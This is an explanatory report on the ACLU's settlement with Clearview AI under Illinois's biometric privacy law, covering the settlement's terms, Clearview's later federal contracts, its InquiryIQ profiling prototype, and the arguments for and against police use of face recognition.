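If in 2028 Illinois banned its police from using face recognition and Clearview sold to them anyway, the organisations could ask the court for permission to sue over those sales. They could not use the same provision to revive their complaint about how Clearview collects faceprints.

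### What could end the permanent ban?

The nationwide ban is permanent, but it no longer applies if a material amendment to BIPA, or to other federal, state or local law, would allow Clearview to serve private customers if the injunction did not exist. Clearview may then ask the court to dissolve the ban, and the plaintiffs may oppose the request. It is unclear from the wording whether the ban would end automatically or only when a judge agreed, but Clearview would be taking a serious risk if it didn't ask first.

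The August 2024 amendment to BIPA should not have this effect, because it limited the damages for violations but did not make the violations lawful. According to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026), a federal appeals ruling has since applied the amendment retroactively, and experts expect this to reduce the value of settlements.

A new exemption would be a more plausible trigger. A bill in the 2025–26 session of the Illinois General Assembly would add one to section 25. Its effect on the ban would depend on which companies it covered. If it covered only a few of Clearview's potential customers, the plaintiffs could argue that it only widened the existing exception for sales consistent with section 25, while Clearview could argue that the whole ban had lapsed. The clause does not specify which reading is correct. A federal law that overrode state biometric privacy laws would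 be a much stronger basis for ending the ban.

It is also unclear what would happen if a court struck down BIPA under the First Amendment. The clause refers to an "amendment" and, unlike the covenant not to sue, does not mention common law, which is law made through judges' decisions. This suggests a court ruling would not trigger the clause, though Clearview could still ask the judge to reconsider an injunction based on an invalid statute.

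### What the plaintiffs asked for and what they got

| Request in the complaint | Result |
|---|---|
| A declaration that Clearview had violated BIPA | None. Clearview admitted no liability and the court did not decide who was right. |
| Destruction of unlawfully collected faceprints | Delayed deletion of the old faceprints, with permission to make them again. |
| Written consent before Clearview takes new faceprints | No general requirement. Illinois residents can opt out, and Clearview must filter some photographs for five years. |
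| Written notice to each person of the collection, its purpose and its duration | No individual notices. Clearview paid for advertisements about the opt-out. |
| A public policy on keeping and destroying biometric data | No such term. |
| Legal fees and costs | $250,000, in four instalments over a year. |

The plaintiffs got little of what they specifically requested. They got their fees and a weak form of deletion, but not the consent requirement that was the centre of their case. Their main gains were the two bans on access, which they had not specifically requested, though they had asked for any other relief that justice required.

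The comparison is a little unfair, because the plaintiffs might have won less at trial. If Clearview had won on the government-contractor exemption, it might have been free to serve Illinois police without any of the restrictions it accepted in the settlement.

### How both sides described it

The ACLU called the settlement a "big win". It was right in its central claim that Clearview can no longer offer its database to most private customers anywhere in the country. But ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler went too far in suggesting that the settlement required Clearview to comply with BIPA nationwide. Clearview can keep making faceprints without people's consent unless a court rejects its claim to an exemption. The ACLU's list of terms also omitted the deletion clause, which lets Clearview make the deleted faceprints again.

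Linda Xóchitl Tortolero, the head of Mujeres Latinas en Acción, called the settlement a win for "the most vulnerable people in Illinois". Her claim is reasonable for someone hiding from a former partner, who can no longer buy access to Clearview and search for her. It is much less convincing for the group's undocumented participants, since federal immigration officers can still use the database.

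Judge Meyerson's order expressly made no final determination on the merits. The ACLU's *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Order and Dismissal* (2022), which Clearview AI consented to, also quoted an Illinois Supreme Court decision stating that a consent order "is not a judicial determination" of the parties' rights. Clearview's 12 May announcement that the agreement "confirms the company's compliance" with Illinois privacy law is therefore wrong, as is Ton-That's reference to "the court's endorsement".

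Clearview had better grounds for saying that the settlement would not change its current business. It had already told a court that it was dropping its private and Illinois customers, and it could still offer governments its database, which by then held more than 20 billion images. It also noted correctly that it would pay no damages, though the plaintiffs had not asked for any.

Ton-That added that Clearview could still sell its face-matching algorithm to businesses without the database. The settlement does allow this, because both bans apply only to the database. His claim that such sales are "fully compliant with BIPA" is harder to accept as a general rule, because an Illinois shop that used the algorithm to make faceprints of its customers would still need their written consent.

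## What has Clearview gone on selling to governments?

The settlement let Clearview keep selling its database to federal agencies and to governments outside Illinois, and both have continued to buy it. In September 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract worth up to $9.2 million, about four times the value of the three-year licence it bought in 2021. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Bureau of Indian Affairs announced smaller purchases in 2026.

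The table lists federal purchases since 2024. Most of the figures come from government records: USAspending (2025) for the largest ICE contract, FPDS's *List of contracts matching your search criteria* (2026) for the Marshals and the Border Patrol, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Facial Recognition Software Licenses* (2026) for CBP's latest plans.

| Agency | Date | Value | Stated purpose |
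|---|---|---|---|
| US Marshals Service | February 2024 to April 2025 | $95,000 | None beyond "software" |
| ICE | September 2024 | Up to about $1.1 million | Forensic software services |
| CBP, for two Border Patrol sectors | 23 June 2025 | $45,000 | None beyond "software" |
| ICE | 5 September 2025 | $3.75 million, or $9.225 million with options | Child sexual exploitation cases and assaults on officers |
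| CBP, for intelligence staff | Notice of 10 February 2026 | $225,000 | "Tactical targeting" and analysis of networks |
| Bureau of Indian Affairs | Notice of 18 September 2026 | No price given | Missing persons, trafficking and child exploitation cases |

The Army's special operations forces also bought a one-year Clearview subscription for five users in March 2025 and have since turned it into a commitment of up to four years, according to Biometric Update's *US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations*.

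Most of these sums are tiny for the federal government, but they don't show how much agencies use Clearview, because one account can run many searches. According to the records leaked in 2020, one Illinois sheriff's office had run nearly 2,000 searches.

### Immigration and Customs Enforcement

ICE's Clearview contract belongs to Homeland Security Investigations, the branch that handles criminal cases rather than routine deportations. According to Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract*, the branch's Dallas office started with a $224,000 contract in 2020 to identify child exploitation suspects. The $2.3 million licence in 2021 gave more of the agency access to the software. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* reports the September 2024 order.

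ICE awarded Clearview the 2025 contract without competition, citing the company's "unique proprietary capabilities". The first year ended on 4 September 2026. ICE had not exercised its options to extend the contract by August, and it is unclear whether it did so before the year ended. Biometric Update reported that ICE could add three more years, but USAspending lists 4 September 2027 as the last possible end date, which would allow only one.

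ICE is allowed to use the software for more than the stated purpose. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology* quotes 2025 wording under which Clearview supports "a broad range of investigations", including finding and arresting suspects. ICE has expanded its use of Clearview before. The ACLU of Northern California obtained emails showing that when ICE bought its first three accounts in June 2019, officials were already considering extending searches to any other "person-of-interest categories" they chose. Agents soon used Clearview in identity theft cases.

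### Customs and Border Protection

CBP's first two orders, both in June 2025, were for the Border Patrol in the field, in the sectors around Spokane, Washington ($30,000) and Yuma, Arizona ($15,000), according to Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations*. In February 2026 the agency announced that it wanted 15 licences for the Border Patrol's intelligence staff and the National Targeting Center, where analysts vet travellers and cargo. At $15,000 a licence, the two earlier orders probably bought three licences in total.

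The notice says only that CBP "intends to negotiate" a contract without competition, with a first year running from 30 September 2026 to 29 September 2027. Trade publications described the February deal as a contract, but it is unclear whether the agency has signed one.

CBP's purpose differs from ICE's. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* quotes contract documents in which CBP wrote that material from the open web helps it identify, screen and stop dangerous passengers entering or leaving the country. A CBP analyst vetting a traveller may have no crime in mind, whereas an ICE agent with a photograph of child abuse is looking for the person who committed a known crime.

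CBP has promised to take no enforcement action "based solely" on a Clearview lead. It also requires Clearview to send monthly reports listing each user and the number of searches they ran, which should make misuse easier to detect. But the public cannot tell how CBP assessed the privacy risks. Homeland Security policy requires an initial privacy analysis when a contractor's system will hold personal information, and that analysis determines whether the department must publish a fuller one. Biometric Update found no published assessment specific to CBP's use of Clearview, but CBP may still have done the initial analysis, which the department doesn't usually publish.

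### The Bureau of Indian Affairs

The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the Interior Department agency that polices much of Indian Country, announced in September that it intended to buy six Clearview accounts (Will, 2026, *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons*). Investigators would use them in cases of human trafficking, online child exploitation, and missing and murdered Indigenous people. The bureau estimates that about 4,200 of the missing and murdered cases remain unsolved.

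The bureau was already using the software, which its privacy officers had listed as "operational" in January 2026 in the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Adapted Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026). Kimery (2026) pointed out in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that this was months before the new procurement. Interior's Park Police had also tested Clearview in April 2020 and stopped using it that June.

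In the assessment, Interior acknowledged that Clearview can produce false matches and that the people in its results may not know anyone is using their pictures this way. Its main safeguard is that trained staff must treat every result as a lead and check it independently before acting. Interior did not tick the form's boxes for a review of algorithmic bias or for a way that individuals could opt out or seek redress. It relies on Clearview's documentation for the software's limitations. It also cited President Biden's executive order on AI as guidance, though President Trump had revoked the order a year before.

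### State and local police

The number of state and local agencies that now use or pay for Clearview is harder to determine, because the company doesn't have to disclose its customers and the available counts are years old. BuzzFeed News published a table of 1,803 public bodies whose employees had used or tested the software before February 2020, but that count includes federal agencies and many free trials. Biometric Update's *Clearview launches facial recognition tools to deblur images and remove masks* reported that Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, claimed 3,100 law enforcement and government customers in October 2021.

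The settlement did not affect the Clearview account of the airport police in Nashville, Tennessee, because they work for a public authority in another state. They have used Clearview since May 2020, according to an airport authority spokesperson cited in Pipitone's September 2026 report, *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. If a Chicago resident changes planes in Nashville, the airport police can search for her face in Clearview's database, but the police at O'Hare cannot do so until the Illinois ban ends.

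### How large is the database now?

Clearview advertises a database of more than 60 billion images. It claimed about three billion when the ACLU sued and more than 20 billion when the case settled, so the database has roughly tripled since the settlement.

All these figures come from Clearview, and they count images rather than people. One person may appear in hundreds. In December 2021, the company told investors it was on track to have 100 billion photographs within a year, enough to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable, according to *Facial recognition firm Clearview AI tells investors it’s seeking massive expansion* (Harwell, 2022). More than four years later, it was still well short of that number.

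### InquiryIQ, a tool that researches the person

After a Clearview search, an investigator still has to read the linked pages, work out who the person is and look for more information. In September 2026, *WIRED* reported that Clearview was testing an AI agent called InquiryIQ to do this work.

InquiryIQ starts from the results of a face search, according to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which summarised the *WIRED* report. The tool can combine those results with names, locations and demographic details, search the web for connections and organise what it finds. Its output can include a person's aliases, addresses, employers, associates and social media accounts.

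InquiryIQ is a prototype, and Clearview says it has not released the tool to the police. The company calls it an "analyst assistant" and says a human would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion, which is reasonable because a detective who searches manually may keep no record.

The main objection is that the effort it takes to research people has protected them. An officer can already look up a stranger's employer and relatives by hand, but few would do this for everyone they photographed at a demonstration. If the work took minutes, officers might search for many more people.

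The other worry is that if the face match is wrong, an agent could assemble an accurate and detailed profile of the wrong person. The profile might expose the mistake, for instance by showing that the person was abroad at the time of the crime. But it might also make a weak match look well supported, because an investigator would see many true facts about someone unconnected to the case.

The settlement would not stop Clearview from offering InquiryIQ to federal agencies or to police outside Illinois.

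### What this means in Illinois

An ICE agent in Chicago may search Clearview's database today, but a Chicago police officer may not until after 11 May 2027. The ban restricts Clearview and does not bind federal agents, so an agent could run a search and tell an Illinois detective the result, which would weaken the restriction on local police.

The U.S. Department of the Interior permits its investigators to share information from Clearview searches with tribal, state and local police during active investigations, provided they share no more than the purpose requires. The department's assessment doesn't mention Illinois, and the policy doesn't show that Illinois police have received anything. Such sharing would most naturally happen in a joint task force, where federal and local officers already work on the same cases. Clearview would probably breach the settlement if it gave an Illinois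 officer on the task force an account, but probably not if a federal colleague ran the search instead.

The settlement's opt-out covers federal searches too, but an undocumented immigrant may reasonably hesitate to send a photograph to a company that supplies ICE.

BIPA will not stop local police from using the database once the Illinois ban ends. That would take a separate state law on police face recognition, and restricting federal agents would generally take an act of Congress. In February 2026, Senators Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and require them to delete the data they collected with it.

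### The case for police use

The best argument for Clearview is that it can identify people who have no mugshot on file. A conventional police search compares a face with mugshots, so it is of little use for identifying a child in an abuse video or an offender with no criminal record. Clearview's database includes people whose photos have appeared on the public web.

In 2019, the *New York Times* later reported, federal investigators had abuse images that showed a man's face, but they did not know who he was. A Clearview search found him in the background of someone else's Instagram photograph. The investigators traced him to Las Vegas, and he eventually received a 35-year prison sentence. He had not posted the picture himself, so searching his own accounts would not have helped even if the investigators had known his name.

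Evidence for the overall benefit is weaker, partly because so much of it comes from Clearview. In October 2026, Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location of 34* (2026) publicised an operation on Long Island with the National Child Protection Task Force. The operation found 34 missing children and teenagers, but it is unclear how many of them a face match helped to find. Investigators on such operations also use phone records, tips and interviews, and might have found some of the children without Clearview.

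### The case against it

A false match can put an innocent person in jail. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, where someone had used stolen credit cards to buy designer handbags. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana, and he spent almost a week in jail. The *New York Times* found that the sheriff's office that obtained the warrant had a contract with only one face recognition company, Clearview. When the detective applied for the warrant, he attributed the identification to a "credible source" and did not mention face recognition.

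Agencies usually respond to this concern by promising to treat matches only as leads. The rule is sensible, but Reid's case shows that how well it works depends heavily on the detective. The case also suggests that there are more wrongful arrests than the known ones, because defendants cannot challenge matches they haven't been told about. There is no good estimate of how often Clearview matches lead to wrongful arrests.

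Poor photographs add to the risk. In 2021 Clearview introduced tools that sharpen blurred pictures and fill in the part of a face hidden by a mask. Aleksander Madry, a machine learning researcher at MIT, expected the tools to be inaccurate and introduce bias. Ton-That advised extra care with results from enhanced images.

A second objection, which applies even when the match is correct, is that police can search for anyone without a warrant or probable cause, as Mother Jones' *Clear and Present Danger* (2025) emphasised. The pages linked in the results may reveal the person's religion, politics, relatives or sexuality. BuzzFeed News reported that public employees had used Clearview to look for their own friends and family, and for Black Lives Matter protesters.

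An officer needs no warrant to read a public web page, as defenders can point out, but the officer normally has to know whose page to read. A warrant requirement would also hinder the most sympathetic cases less than its opponents might fear. An investigator with an image of child abuse already has evidence of a serious crime to show a judge, and the rule could include an exception for emergencies. The requirement would mostly obstruct searches for people whom the police have no particular reason to suspect.

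The third objection concerns immigration enforcement. According to Will, a 2021 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described federal agents using Clearview to identify people who had been deported and had tried to re-enter the country. Some of those people may also have committed serious crimes, but this is the kind of search that worried Mujeres Latinas en Acción. The published purpose of ICE's 2025 contract does not include finding people to deport, and agents who scan faces in the street use a separate tool called Mobile Fortify.
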